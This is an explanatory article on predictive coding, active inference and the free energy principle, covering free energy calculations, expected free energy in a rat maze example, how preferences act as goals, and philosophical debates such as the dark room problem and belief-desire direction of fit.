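# Predictive processing, active inference and goals in artificial neural networks

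## What do predictive coding, active inference and the free energy principle claim?

Predictive processing is the theory that the brain constantly predicts the signals its senses will deliver, compares the predictions with what arrives, and uses the differences, called prediction errors, to correct itself. Active inference extends the idea to behaviour. An agent can also remove a prediction error by acting to make the world match the prediction, and on this view a goal is a special kind of prediction. Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London, did most to develop active inference, along with a more general claim that he calls the free energy principle. These ideas are expressed in statistical terms that can describe computers as well as brains, so researchers have applied them to artificial neural networks, the technology behind most current AI systems, and have asked whether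 such networks have goals or intentions.

### Networks and feedback

An artificial neural network is a large mathematical function made of simple units. Each unit multiplies each of its input numbers by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple curve. Its output goes to other units, usually layer by layer, until the last layer gives an answer, such as the name of the animal in a photograph or the next word of a text.

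A new network has random weights, so its answers are useless. To train it, a program feeds in an example and uses a formula called the loss to measure how bad the answer was. The program then works out, usually by backpropagation, whether a slightly higher or lower value of each weight would have reduced the loss, and shifts each weight a little in that direction. After enough repetitions, the network answers well. In reinforcement learning, the feedback is a reward, such as the score in a game, and the program changes the weights to make behaviour that led to more reward more likely.

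The training program calculates the loss. After training, a network usually runs with fixed weights, and nothing calculates a loss. An ordinary network also has only one loss, measured at the output. Millidge, Seth and Buckley (2021), in *Predictive Coding*, contrast this with predictive coding networks, where every layer reduces its own prediction errors.

### Generative models, surprise and free energy

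A generative model is a probability distribution over observations and their hidden causes. For example, someone indoors sees a flash at the window, which may or may not come from a nearby thunderstorm. Before the flash, "storm" and "no storm" each had a prior probability of 0.5. The probability of a flash is 0.8 if there is a storm and 0.2 if there is none (passing headlights, perhaps). The model therefore assigns "storm and flash" a probability of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and "no storm and flash" a probability of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. The total probability of a flash is the sum of these, 0.5.

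The surprise of an observation is the negative logarithm of its probability under the model, here −ln 0.5 = 0.693. Improbable observations have high surprise. *Decision-Making in Repeated Games* gives the example of an elephant in an office. Surprise in this technical sense does not require anyone to feel surprised.

What should the observer now believe about the storm? Bayes' rule gives the answer directly. The share of the flash's probability that comes from storms is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8, so the correct belief after the flash, the posterior, is 0.8 for a storm and 0.2 against. With two hidden states this is trivial. But the calculation needs the total probability of the observation, summed over every possible cause, and as Mann, Pain and Kirchhoff (2022), in *Free energy*, explain, that sum is often impossible to compute when the causes are many or continuous. Statisticians then take a detour.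 They try out candidate beliefs and score each one by its variational free energy, F, for which they do not need the total. With w for the hidden state, x for the observation, p for the generative model and q for the candidate belief, the score is

F = Σ q(w) ln( q(w) / p(w) ) − Σ q(w) ln p(x | w)

where both sums run over the hidden states. The first sum is the complexity, which measures how far the belief has moved from the prior. The second is the accuracy, which measures how well the belief explains the observation. Free energy is complexity minus accuracy, so a low score goes to a belief that explains the flash without straying further from the prior than it has to.

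| Belief that a storm is near | Complexity | Accuracy | Free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (the prior, unchanged) | 0 | −0.916 | 0.916 |
| 0.8 (the correct posterior) | 0.193 | −0.500 | 0.693 |
| 1.0 (certainty) | 0.693 | −0.223 | 0.916 |

An observer who ignores the flash and one who jumps to certainty both end up with a free energy of 0.916. Free energy is lowest when the belief is 0.8, the posterior given by Bayes' rule, and there it equals the surprise, 0.693. Free energy can be rewritten as surprise plus the divergence between the belief and the correct posterior. Since a divergence is never negative, free energy can never fall below surprise. *On the Minimal Theory of Consciousness Implicit in Active Inference* (2024) also notes that the two are equal exactly when the belief is correct. For the unchanged prior, the divergence is 0.223, which is the gap between its free energy and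 the surprise.

The observer therefore cannot get its free energy below 0.693 by changing its beliefs. Only an observation that the model rates as more probable could do that, and this example has none, because "no flash" also has a probability of 0.5. In general, an agent can lower its free energy by revising its beliefs or by acting to change what it observes.

The terms "belief" and "free energy" can mislead. A "belief" in this literature is a probability distribution, and *Learning action-oriented models through active inference* cautions that it need not be a belief in the cognitive sense. The term "free energy" comes from physics, where the same mathematics was used to approximate the behaviour of complicated physical systems before Geoffrey Hinton and other machine learning researchers adopted it in the 1980s. Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022), in *The free energy principle made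 simpler but not too simple*, state that free energy in this sense is not the free energy of statistical mechanics.

### Four claims with similar names

Predictive coding is an algorithm in which each layer of a network predicts the activity of the layer next to it and adjusts itself to reduce the errors. Predictive processing is a theory of the brain in which perception, learning and action all reduce prediction error. Active inference is a theory of how agents choose what to do. The free energy principle is the claim that any system that stays distinct from its surroundings can be described as minimising variational free energy. A person can accept one of these and reject the others. An engineer can run predictive coding on a computer without holding any view about the cortex, and finding prediction errors in the cortex would not show whether bacteria minimise free energy.

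Researchers use these names inconsistently. Millidge and colleagues use "predictive coding" for both the theory of the brain and the algorithm. *Unveiling Secrets of Brain Function With Generative Modeling* (2024) reports that some researchers reserve the term for one model from 1999, while others find that usage too narrow.

The theory of the brain has the longest history. In the 1860s the German physicist and physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz argued that perception is unconscious inference. The visual world seems to stay still when people move their eyes, but it jumps when they press a finger against the eyeball. Helmholtz concluded that the brain uses a record of its own eye movements to predict and cancel the motion they cause. The world jumps under the finger's pressure because the brain has not predicted that motion.

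The term "coding" in predictive coding came from engineering. Early schemes for saving bandwidth in video transmission sent only the difference between each frame and the one before, in effect predicting that nothing would move. In 1982 Srinivasan, Laughlin and Dubs proposed that cells in the retina do something similar across space, signalling how far the brightness at one point differs from the brightness predicted from the surrounding points. David Mumford extended the idea to the whole cortex in 1992, proposing that higher areas send down templates and lower areas send back only what the templates don't match, but he ran no simulations.

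Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard did so in 1999. Their small simulated network reproduced endstopping, a puzzling property of some neurons in the visual cortex. Such a neuron fires in response to a short bar but not when the bar continues beyond the patch of the visual field to which the neuron responds. If signals only travelled upwards, the neuron would receive no information from outside its patch. In Rao and Ballard's network, a higher layer, which covers a wider area, predicts that bars continue. A short bar violates this prediction, so the unit that carries the error becomes active.

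Jiang and Rao (2021), in *Predictive Coding Theories of Cortical Function*, list a growing number of recordings from real brains that support predictive coding. For example, some neurons in the visual cortex of rodents respond when the scene doesn't move the way the animal's own running should make it move. Rao is reviewing evidence for his own model, however. *Unveiling Secrets of Brain Function With Generative Modeling* gives a less favorable assessment, describing the experimental support as varied and the models as often too unspecific to confirm or refute.

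In a series of papers from 2003, Friston identified the quantity that Rao and Ballard's network reduces with variational free energy, which made the network a method of approximate Bayesian inference. The treatment of action came from cybernetics. From the 1940s, cyberneticists described goal-directed behaviour as a loop in which a system sets a desired state, measures how far the sensed state is from it, and acts to reduce the difference. Pezzulo, Parr and Friston (2024), in *Active inference as a theory of sentient behavior*, count this among the roots of active inference and see the joining of perception and action under one quantity as a key innovation of the theory.

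The claims then grew quickly. According to Mann and colleagues, Friston held by 2006 that minimising free energy is almost everything the brain does, and by 2012 that it is almost everything any biological system does. His monograph *A free energy principle for a particular physics* (2019) attempts a theory of every "thing" that can be statistically distinguished from other things. The claims about the brain drew on models that matched data, but the claim about all living systems rests on a mathematical argument about what a system must look like if it persists, so the successes of predictive coding in the visual cortex don't support it.

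Friston and colleagues present the free energy principle as an answer to the question "if things exist, what must they do?" They compare it to the principle of least action in physics, a general description that cannot itself be falsified. In their view, a researcher makes a testable claim only by committing to a specific generative model for a specific system. *Forced Friends* rejects the comparison with least action.

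### Markov blankets and POMDPs

To say anything about every "thing", Friston needs a definition of a thing, and he takes it from statistics. A Markov blanket, a term that goes back to the computer scientist Judea Pearl, is a set of states that separates a system's inside from its outside in the following sense: for anyone who knows the state of the blanket, learning about the outside adds no further information about the inside, or the other way round. In symbols,

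p(outside, inside | blanket) = p(outside | blanket) × p(inside | blanket)

Friston divides the blanket into sensory states, which the inside does not directly influence, and active states, which the outside does not directly influence. According to *Markov blankets, information geometry and stochastic thermodynamics*, these are the sensory receptors and the muscles for a brain, and the cell membrane and the actin filaments beneath it for a bacillus. The boundary is statistical, and according to *Markov blankets in the brain*, it need not coincide with a physical boundary. In the toy agents of Mann and colleagues, the blanket consists of the inputs and outputs, and this reading applies easily to a neural network.

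Internal and external states still affect each other through the blanket, so the internal states come to carry information about the external ones. Friston interprets the internal states as encoding beliefs about the external states, and changes in the internal states as inference. This interpretation can be applied to a cell as well as a brain.

Active inference needs a practical way to write down a decision problem. For choices made in separate steps, modellers mostly use the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. In a POMDP, the world is in some hidden state, the agent receives an observation that depends on that state, and the agent's action helps determine the next state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the action.

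Pezzulo and colleagues describe an active inference model of a memory test. A person looks at a cross on a screen, a target appears briefly near the edge and vanishes, and after a delay the person must look where it was. The hidden states are the direction of gaze, which changes with the person's decisions; the target's location, which is fixed but unknown at first; and the stage of the task, which advances in a predictable order. The model compares possible courses of action, called policies, by their expected free energy, a score based on how well the predicted outcomes match the agent's preferences and how much the agent would learn.

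### What "goal" can mean for a network

Suppose engineers train a network to steer a simulated boat into a harbour, and the harbour happens to lie to the north in every training run. People who speak of this network's goal may mean any of three things.

They may mean the loss, for instance the distance between the boat and the harbour at the end of a run. The loss explains how the weights got their values. But it is part of the training program, and it does not determine where the finished network will steer when the harbour lies to the south.

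They may mean a pattern that an observer sees. The boat reaches the harbour from many starting points and goes round obstacles, so an observer would naturally describe it as trying to get there. Such descriptions are useful and easy to give. Mann and colleagues point out that one can treat a ball bearing as though it were trying to minimise its gravitational energy, since it rolls to the lowest point nearby, but they do not think this makes it the same kind of thing as an animal that seeks low ground to evade predators. The observer also can't tell from the training runs whether the boat heads for the harbour or heads north, because both descriptions fit equally well.

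Or they may mean a state inside the network that represents the destination and steers the boat towards it. To support this claim about mechanism, a researcher would have to find the activity that represents the harbour's position, alter it, and see the boat take a sensible route to the new position. Mann and colleagues also say that a system that uses representations to act successfully differs in important ways from one that an observer can merely treat as if it did.

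By itself, the free energy principle supports only the observer's kind of description, because it concerns how any persisting thing can be described. By contrast, in active inference models like those Pezzulo and colleagues build, the modeller writes the preferred outcomes into the generative model, and the calculation that selects each action uses them.

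## How can a prediction work as a goal?

An agent normally revises a prediction when the evidence contradicts it. In active inference, the agent keeps some predictions fixed and acts to make the evidence match them. Researchers use this idea to explain how a body moves and how an agent chooses a plan.

### Moving an arm by predicting it

Suppose a person is about to bend an arm that lies straight on a table. Sensors in the muscles and joints constantly signal the arm's position. On the conventional account of movement, the brain works out how hard each muscle should pull and sends the commands. On the active inference account, the brain predicts the signals the sensors would send if the arm were already bent.

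At that moment the prediction is false, because the signals still come from a straight arm. The prediction error reaches reflexes that link the position sensors to the muscles, and the reflexes contract whichever muscles will reduce the error. As the arm bends, the signals approach the predicted ones. The movement stops when they match, and by then it has made the prediction true.

The brain could also have removed the error by accepting that the arm was straight. For the arm to move, the prediction has to persist despite the evidence against it, so in models of movement the brain usually gives little weight to signals about the arm's position as the movement begins.

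*Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles* (Kenny, 2025) applies the same account to the internal organs. All action consists of reflexes that contract muscles or secrete hormones, and each reflex fulfils a prediction about signals from inside the body. Predictions about sights and sounds may be less precise, since an agent has only limited control over what it sees and hears.

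Friston, FitzGerald and colleagues (2017), in *Active Inference*, apply this division of labour to models in which an agent acts in separate steps. The agent first predicts what it should observe next, given its beliefs about the world and the plans it is considering. A reflex-like rule then picks the action whose result will differ least from that prediction. The rule does no planning. The behaviour is purposeful only because the prediction is optimistic, meaning that it is biased towards outcomes the agent prefers.

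Reflexes can therefore explain how a prediction moves an arm, but not why the brain predicted a bent arm rather than a straight one. To choose between them, the agent needs a way to compare plans.

### Scoring a plan by its expected free energy

In active inference, a goal is a prior preference, a probability distribution over future observations or states. An agent whose prior preference gives food a probability of 0.60 will tend to seek food. The 0.60 is a preference rather than a forecast, so the same agent may calculate, from everything it knows, that a certain move has only a 0.5 probability of bringing food. The agent plans by comparing its forecasts with its preferences.

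*Whence the Expected Free Energy?* (Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley, 2020) describes this as reversing the usual question of how to reach a goal. The agent assumes that it has reached its goal and infers which actions it most probably took.

The agent cannot compute the variational free energy of an observation that it has not yet made. It can only average over the observations that a policy would probably bring. The resulting score is the expected free energy, G. As before, w stands for the hidden state and x for the observation. Let π be a policy, q the agent's forecast and p* its prior preference. Then

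G(π) = Σ q(x | π) ln( q(x | π) / p*(x) ) + Σ q(w | π) H[ p(x | w) ]

Lower scores are better. The first sum is the risk, which measures how far the forecast outcomes diverge from the preferred ones. The second is the ambiguity. H stands for entropy, a measure of unpredictability, so ambiguity is high where even someone who knew the hidden state could not predict what they would observe, as in Friston and colleagues' example of a noisy discotheque.

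The same quantity can also take this form:

G(π) = − I(π) − Σ q(x | π) ln p*(x)

Here I is the expected information gain, the average amount by which the next observation will change the agent's belief about the hidden state. The remaining sum is the expected log preference, which is higher when the policy leads to outcomes the agent prefers. Both terms are logarithms of probabilities, so they share a unit, and a gain in one can make up for a loss in the other. For example, learning the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds adds ln 2, or about 0.693, to the policy's score. That exactly offsets getting an outcome to which the agent's preferences give half the probability.

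Finally, the agent turns the scores into probabilities with a function called the softmax:

probability of π = exp( −γ G(π) ) / Σ exp( −γ G(π′) )

The sum is over all available policies. The precision, γ, sets how strongly the agent favours policies with lower G. At γ = 0 it chooses at random, and at very high values it nearly always chooses the policy with the lowest G.

### A maze with food, a shock and a cue

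A rat stands at the centre of a maze. Food is equally likely to be in the left or right arm, and the other arm gives an electric shock. At a third location, one of two cue signals shows which arm holds the food. The rat's prior preference assigns a probability of 0.60 to food, 0.01 to the shock and 0.195 to each cue signal.

If the rat enters an arm blind, it forecasts food and shock with a probability of 0.5 each. The risk is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.60) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.01) = 1.86. There is no ambiguity, because anyone who knew where the food was would also know what each arm would bring. If the rat visits the cue instead, it forecasts each signal with a probability of 0.5, and the risk is ln(0.5/0.195) = 0.94. The second form of the formula gives the same totals:

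| First move | Information gain | Expected log preference | G | Probability (γ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visit the cue | 0.693 | −1.635 | 0.94 | 0.56 |
| Enter the left arm | 0.693 | −2.558 | 1.86 | 0.22 |
| Enter the right arm | 0.693 | −2.558 | 1.86 | 0.22 |

The cue is the most probable choice. With a precision of 4 instead of 1, its probability would rise from 0.56 to 0.95.

If the cue shows that the food is on the left, the rat forecasts food in the left arm with certainty, so that arm's score is −ln 0.60 = 0.51. The right arm's score is −ln 0.01 = 4.61. Looking at the cue again would teach the rat nothing, so the score for doing so worsens from 0.94 to 1.63. At a precision of 1, the rat enters the left arm with a probability of about 0.75, looks at the cue again with a probability of 0.24 and enters the right arm, where it gets a shock, with a probability of 0.01. The rat has sought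 information first and then food, although nobody programmed that order.

The rat favors the cue on its first move because it can learn from the cue without risking a shock. The table shows that curiosity doesn't explain this preference, since all three moves bring the same information. A rat that enters an arm without checking the cue also finds out where the food is, whether it gets fed or shocked. The information term therefore cancels out, and the probabilities would be exactly the same without it.

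The information term matters if the maze also contains a broken cue, which shows the same two signals at random. Its outcomes are just as preferred as those at the working cue, but they carry no information. The broken cue therefore scores 1.63, and the rat is twice as likely to choose the working cue. In the first form of the formula, the same penalty of 0.693 appears as ambiguity.

Friston and colleagues simulated a similar maze, in which a rat could make two moves and could not leave an arm once it had entered. The rat preferred food to a neutral outcome by a factor of about 20. After the first couple of trials, the food stayed on the same side. For the first 20 of 32 trials, the rat went to the cue and then to the food. After that, it was confident enough about the food's location to skip the cue and go straight there. It needed no separate rule for when to stop exploring, because the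 cue became less informative as the rat grew more certain.

With two moves, the agent also has to anticipate that it will use what it learns. A fixed plan such as "cue, then left" scores 0.94 + 1.86 = 2.81, because half the time the cue points right and the plan still leads left. A plan to go to the cue and then wherever it points scores 0.94 + 0.51 = 1.45. An agent that scores only fixed sequences therefore undervalues information.

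In *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries (2026) measured this effect in a maze with random transitions. The agent could take a small safe reward or try for a larger one, whose location it could learn only from a cue. After visiting the cue, it landed on a random square, so its next move had to depend on where it was. A planner that scored fixed sequences of actions by expected free energy visited the cue in 66% of 200 episodes and won the larger reward in 61%. Two planners that allowed for the agent's later reactions visited the cue every time and succeeded in 94% and 100% of episodes.

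### Choosing the preferences

In most models the modeller specifies p*, since the formula for G does not determine it and active inference agents generally have no way to learn what they should prefer. The modeller has to decide what the preferences are about, how sharp they are and whether they include intermediate steps towards the goal.

Preferences can concern observations or hidden states. For example, one driver may prefer the observation "the fuel gauge shows full", while another prefers the state "the tank is full". If the gauge sticks at full, the first driver still has what they prefer, but the second does not once they learn of the fault. The two kinds of preference are equivalent in a model where each state produces exactly one observation, which no other state produces.

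*Reframing the Expected Free Energy* (Champion, Bowman and colleagues, 2024) examines models in which preferences over observations and states have to fit together in one distribution. It finds that when observations are unreliable, the modeller cannot freely choose the preferences over observations. For instance, if a smoke alarm sounds 10% of the time even when there is no fire, no combination of preferred states would make silence more than 90% probable, so the agent cannot have a preference of 0.99 for silence.

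Champion and colleagues also criticise the notation. Papers on active inference often use the same symbol, P(o), for the agent's preference for an observation and for the probability that its generative model assigns to that observation. But the probability changes as the agent learns, while the preference usually stays fixed. Treating them as one quantity introduces hidden inconsistencies into derivations. In the maze, it would mean confusing the rat's preference, 0.60, with its forecast, 0.5.

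Preferences can also be hard or soft. A hard preference puts nearly all the probability on one state, while a soft one spreads it, for instance by giving more to squares nearer the goal. And the modeller can supply a single preference for the whole task or a different one for each time step, which amounts to a list of intermediate goals. This is known as goal shaping. (In inductive planning, by contrast, the agent itself works backwards from the goal.)

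In December 2025, Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri compared the four combinations in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*. Their agents started in the top left corner of a three-by-three grid and had to reach the bottom right corner. The agents could see which square they were on, but they had to learn what each action did and kept no record of their actions. Of the 256 possible sequences of four moves, six led to the goal. The researchers trained ten agents of each kind for 200 episodes.

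All ten agents with hard preferences and intermediate goals reached the corner in every episode from the eighth onwards. Agents with soft preferences and intermediate goals took longer to learn and still failed occasionally late in training. Without intermediate goals, both kinds of agent learned more slowly. Their success rates fell sharply around episode 50 and then recovered, with at least 60% of agents succeeding in most later episodes. Here, agents with soft preferences reached the goal 15% of the time, compared with 14.2% for those with hard preferences, but with only ten agents of each kind, this difference is weak evidence of an advantage.

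The most successful agents learned the least about the grid. They settled on one route, while the agents without intermediate goals eventually discovered all six. Torresan and colleagues suggest that the second group might cope better if something blocked a path, but they did not test this.

They also found that the agents without intermediate goals came to rate some failing sequences above successful ones. To illustrate how this can happen, suppose a hard preference gives the goal square 0.92 and each of the other eight squares 0.01 at every step. A sequence that the agent knows to be successful passes through three wrong squares, which add a risk of 4.61 each, before reaching the goal, which adds 0.08. The total is 13.90. For a sequence that the agent has hardly tried, it has no idea where it will be at any step, so its forecast is spread evenly over the nine squares. That forecast diverges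 from the preference by only 1.91 per step, or 7.62 over four steps. The agent therefore prefers the unknown sequence, which has the lower total risk, to the one that works. With hard intermediate goals, every step of the right route matches the preference for that step, and the route's total risk falls to 0.33.

Risk therefore implicitly steers the agents towards the unfamiliar, in addition to the formula's explicit reward for learning. Two other parts of the method limited the harm to performance. The agents also scored each sequence by its variational free energy, which penalised sequences with uncertain consequences. They then took the action with the most total support across all 256 sequences, rather than simply following the top-rated one. Wrong actions still sometimes received slightly more support, which caused the drops in performance.

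These results show how much an active inference agent's success can depend on how someone specifies its goal. Torresan and colleagues conclude that specifying a preference distribution effectively corresponds to designing a reward function in reinforcement learning. They also say that minimising free energy does not by itself make an agent goal-directed.

### Does expected free energy follow from free energy minimisation?

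The modeller chooses the preferences, but proponents of active inference have claimed that the rest of the expected free energy formula follows from first principles. This claim matters most for the information term. Engineers who want a reinforcement learning agent to explore often add a novelty bonus by hand. If expected free energy follows from free energy minimisation, an active inference agent's curiosity does not have to be added this way.

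The usual argument that an agent must expect its policies to minimise free energy is a *reductio ad absurdum*. According to the free energy principle, everything about an organism changes to minimise free energy, including whatever determines its policies. If an agent did not expect its policies to minimise free energy in the future, it would choose policies that failed to do so, and it would not be a system that minimises free energy. Since the future is uncertain, the agent has to minimise expected free energy.

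Millidge and colleagues object that this argument does not establish which quantity counts as free energy in the future. They constructed what they regard as the most natural candidate and called it the free energy of the future. Writing p̃ for a generative model with the preferences built in, they compared two averages over the outcomes that a policy would bring:

free energy of the future = average of [ ln q(w | x) − ln p̃(x, w) ]

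expected free energy = average of [ ln q(w | π) − ln p̃(x, w) ]

The free energy of the future and the expected free energy differ only in which belief they use: the agent's belief after the observation for the former, and its belief before the observation for the latter. Expected free energy therefore equals the free energy of the future minus the information gain, and Millidge and colleagues conclude that the drive to explore is "present by construction".

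Ordinary variational free energy instead penalises information gain, because its complexity term penalises any move away from the prior. When Millidge and colleagues split the free energy of the future into accuracy and complexity, information gain is again penalised, and they infer that an agent minimising this quantity would explore as little as possible. The effect is milder in the rat's maze, where the preferences attach directly to outcomes. Adding the information gain back raises the working cue's score from 0.94 to 1.63, the same as the broken cue's, so the rat would have no reason to choose one over the other.

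Variational free energy is useful because it is never lower than surprise, so reducing it limits how large surprise can be. The free energy of the future has the same relationship to expected surprise. Expected free energy is normally lower than expected surprise, so reducing it doesn't guarantee a limit on expected surprise.

As a replacement, Millidge and colleagues proposed minimising the divergence between the future the agent predicts and the future it desires. This quantity contains an information term and becomes ordinary variational free energy once the observation arrives, so an agent could use it for both perception and planning. But it also draws the agent to places with unpredictable observations. In the maze, this cancels the penalty for ambiguity, and the two cues tie again at 0.94. Millidge and colleagues did not argue against using expected free energy in practice, and they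 left open whether a sound derivation exists in the continuous-time version of the theory.

Champion and colleagues later described this gap more precisely. They point out that variational free energy has one clear definition from which all its other forms follow, whereas expected free energy has at least four forms and no agreed starting point. They tried two possible definitions. The first yields all four forms, but nobody had justified it, and it restricts the preferences as in the smoke alarm example. The second has a known justification but yields only two of the forms.

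Kenny is more critical, finding that the standard formula for expected free energy is not the expected value of a variational free energy. To derive it as one, he needs two approximations that together imply that future observations carry no information about future states. This undermines the formula, because its appeal is that it rewards gaining information. Kenny replaces expected free energy with a single divergence between the agent's predictions and its model, which the agent minimises in both perception and action.

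Defenders have replied in two ways. In one, *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (2025) traces the formula to a different source, the path integral formulation of the free energy principle, which deals with whole trajectories of a system instead of its state at one moment. On this view, the agent has a prior belief that it will follow paths with low expected free energy. This avoids the step that Millidge and colleagues attacked, but the formula is then only as well supported as the general claims about persisting systems that the path integral argument relies on.

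In reply, Nuijten and colleagues keep ordinary variational free energy as the only quantity to minimise and change the generative model instead. Alongside the prior preferences, they add "epistemic priors", factors that make a plan more probable if it keeps options open, leads to unambiguous observations or teaches the agent something. They prove that minimising variational free energy under this enlarged model amounts to minimising expected free energy plus a penalty for changing beliefs.

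They then tested agents with and without the epistemic priors. In a maze with two arms and a cue, agents with the priors visited the cue in all 200 episodes and always found the reward. Agents without the priors never visited the cue and found the reward about half the time, as they would by guessing. In a larger task, where the agent had to find a key and unlock a door, agents succeeded in 89% of episodes with or without the priors, because they came across the key and the door just by moving around.

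The proof shows that planning and perception can share one objective, but not that minimising free energy leads to curiosity. Nuijten and colleagues state that they constructed the epistemic priors to produce expected free energy, so the designers still supply the drive to explore, but in the model instead of the objective. The priors are also unusual because they depend on beliefs the agent forms while planning, whereas a prior normally comes first. *Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing* (2026) extends the method to agents that are still learning how their world works, and again changes the model rather than the objective.

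*Expected free energy as an information constraint on the Bethe Lagrangian* (2026) objects to storing the drive to seek information in the model, where it has a fixed weight. It instead makes information-seeking a constraint on planning, so that the drive switches off when the agent does not need it. The paper treats goals similarly, so a modeller can require, for example, that a plan keep the probability of a shock below 5%. That requirement would also send the rat to the cue before it entered an arm, without any prior belief that it will be fed. The paper rejects the idea that an agent knows desired outcomes in advance, and therefore that a goal has to be a prediction.

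## Can predictions do the work of desires?

People can predict pain at the dentist without wanting it. Philosophers have therefore objected that a system that only predicts would want nothing and have no reason to act. The best-known version is the dark room problem.

### The dark room problem

An agent that acts only to avoid surprise should find a dark, silent room and stay there, because nothing in the room would contradict its predictions. Animals don't do this, and people who stay in such a room long enough find it unbearable. Klein (2018), in *What do predictive coders want?*, traces the idea to David Mumford's 1992 paper on the cortex. Mumford remarked that the cortex seems to strive for perfect prediction, a kind of Nirvana in which nothing is surprising. Critics later turned his observation into an objection.

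Sun and Firestone (2020) argue in *The Dark Room Problem* that hunger need not drive the agent out, because hunger in a dark room is easy to predict. They quote Klein's forecast for someone lying there with closed eyes: "I will get more and more hungry, and then die". If only prediction errors can move an agent, hunger that it predicts correctly gives it no reason to leave.

Another answer is curiosity. *Curious Inferences* (Seth, Millidge and colleagues, 2020) argues that an agent that minimises expected free energy will leave the room to learn. But Millidge and other critics have also argued that the formula's reward for learning does not follow from free energy minimisation.

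An agent's curiosity also runs out once it has explored its surroundings. Suppose an agent in a dark room knows four kinds of scene, including darkness, and gives each a preference of 0.25. The dark room scores 1.39, where lower is better. An unexplored room next door, equally likely to hold any of the four scenes, scores 0 because the agent would learn which one is there, so the agent leaves the dark room. Once it knows the second room, that room also scores 1.39, and the agent has no reason to prefer it to the dark one.

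*The Problems with Prediction* describes the dark room problem as several related concerns, and curiosity addresses only some of them. Curiosity gives the agent a reason to leave the room, but not to look for food instead of another unexplored room.

Friston, Thornton and the philosopher Andy Clark gave a different reply in 2012, arguing that the objection rests on a misunderstanding of surprise, which always depends on a model. As *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* explains, an agent's model includes inherited or learned prior beliefs, such as an expectation that the agent will not be dehydrated. If a person's model assigns a probability of 0.01 to sitting in an empty dark room, being there has a surprise of 4.61, however uniform the darkness is. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* adds that a bat might well expect to be in the dark.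 On this view, people look for food because their models include a prior expectation of being fed. Friston has explained the search for company in the same way, by a prior belief that brains don't like to be alone.

Sun and Firestone accept that this explains why the agent leaves the room, but they worry that it explains too much. They compare the problem to a dispute in the 1950s between the psychologist B. F. Skinner and the linguist Noam Chomsky. Skinner held that people do what past rewards have reinforced. When critics pointed to activities that nobody rewards, such as talking to oneself, he answered that people reinforce themselves. Chomsky objected that "reinforcement" then explains nothing, because it fits any behaviour. Sun and Firestone see the same danger in saying that people dance because they predict that they won't keep still. Either people do not make such predictions, or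 a theorist can supply a suitable one for anything they do, which amounts to adding desires to the theory and calling them predictions.

Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark (2020) reply in *Controlled Optimism* that ordinary explanations are no better, since it is also circular to say that people give to charity because they want to be charitable. They claim that their own theory is testable because, once a researcher has specified an organism's body, surroundings and initial expectations, everything else must follow from reducing prediction error over the long term.

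This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks that the word "desire" explains more than the word "prediction", but it does not remove the difficulty, because the theory still uses initial expectations to explain what desires would explain. The theory is testable only if researchers can establish those expectations without looking at the behaviour they are supposed to explain. Physiological evidence might establish an animal's expectations about its blood sugar or body temperature, but it is harder to see what evidence would establish an expectation of dancing.

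### Direction of fit

Much of this debate depends on the Humean view, named after David Hume, that explaining an action requires both a belief and a desire. A man drinks a glass of water because he wants to quench his thirst and believes that water will quench it. He would have no reason to drink without the desire, and he would not know what to do about his thirst without the belief.

Philosophers distinguish beliefs from desires by their direction of fit. A belief should change to fit the world, just as a map should be corrected if it shows a bridge where there is none. An agent tries to change the world to fit a desire, the way builders construct the bridge shown in an architect's plan.

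In *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds*, Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum add that for a Humean, desires cannot be reduced to beliefs, and only desires can motivate. An opponent can accept two directions of fit but hold that one kind of state can have either, as many supporters of predictive processing do.

Such a theory has to explain why the brain sometimes acts to make a prediction true instead of revising it. A thirsty person could stop predicting a drink, which is often easier than finding one. The usual explanation is that the brain holds some predictions too firmly for evidence to change them.

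Klein argues that this solution leads to a dilemma. Suppose a person's stubborn prediction is "I drink water when I'm thirsty", and they then learn that the local water is contaminated. They should stop drinking it, so the prediction has to be revisable. But if ordinary evidence can revise it, a long thirst would count as evidence that the person doesn't drink when thirsty, and they would stop looking for water. A theorist could add exceptions for contaminated water, religious fasts and hunger strikes, but the list would never end, and people have to learn some of the exceptions, such as the rules of a fast. The case is simple for a Humean, because the person's beliefs about water change with the evidence and their desire shifts to bottled drinks.

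In his 2018 paper, Klein concludes that the proposed solutions to the dark room problem either fail to match real behaviour or require impossible amounts of computation. He allows that the free energy principle might avoid these objections, but only as a highly idealised model that is literally false of real organisms.

Junker and colleagues also cite Colombo (2017) for an argument based on the success of rival theories. Reinforcement learning and Bayesian decision theory both compute an outcome's probability separately from its value, and both have explained a good deal of behaviour. This gives the Humean view some support, although a theory with only one kind of state might explain the same behaviour.

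### Can one state be both a belief and a desire?

In *Beyond desire?* (2019), Clark argues that predictions can serve as desires. He describes desires as webs of prior "beliefs" that shape an agent's predictions, some of which are positioned to bring about actions. Van de Cruys and colleagues likewise see "no essential difference" between desires and predictions. They treat direction of fit as a matter of degree that depends on precision, the weight the brain gives to a prediction or to the evidence against it. A very precise prediction produces action, while a less precise one is revised to fit the evidence. In their example, a child's view of herself as brilliant at mathematics is at first a goal, but it becomes more like a belief when she discovers that she is not very good and revises it. They suggest that in a hunger striker, social or ideological expectations temporarily have more precision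 than the body's expectation of food.

*Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain* (Yon, Heyes and Press, 2020) raises the sharpest objection to replacing desires with predictions. Giving more weight, or precision, to a prediction means giving less to the evidence. Suppose a cup stands 30 centimetres from someone's hand, and the brain gives the prediction "my hand is at the cup" nine times the weight of the signals that place the hand at its starting point. Before the hand has moved, the brain estimates that it is already 27 centimetres closer to the cup. The prediction is strong enough to drive the movement, but it makes the brain badly wrong about where the hand is.

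Yet people keep track of their hands as they reach, and they correct the movement if something disturbs it. To do so, they need both an accurate estimate of where the hand is and a representation of where it should go. Yon and colleagues accept that some levels of the nervous system may not separate the two, but they claim that at least one level must.

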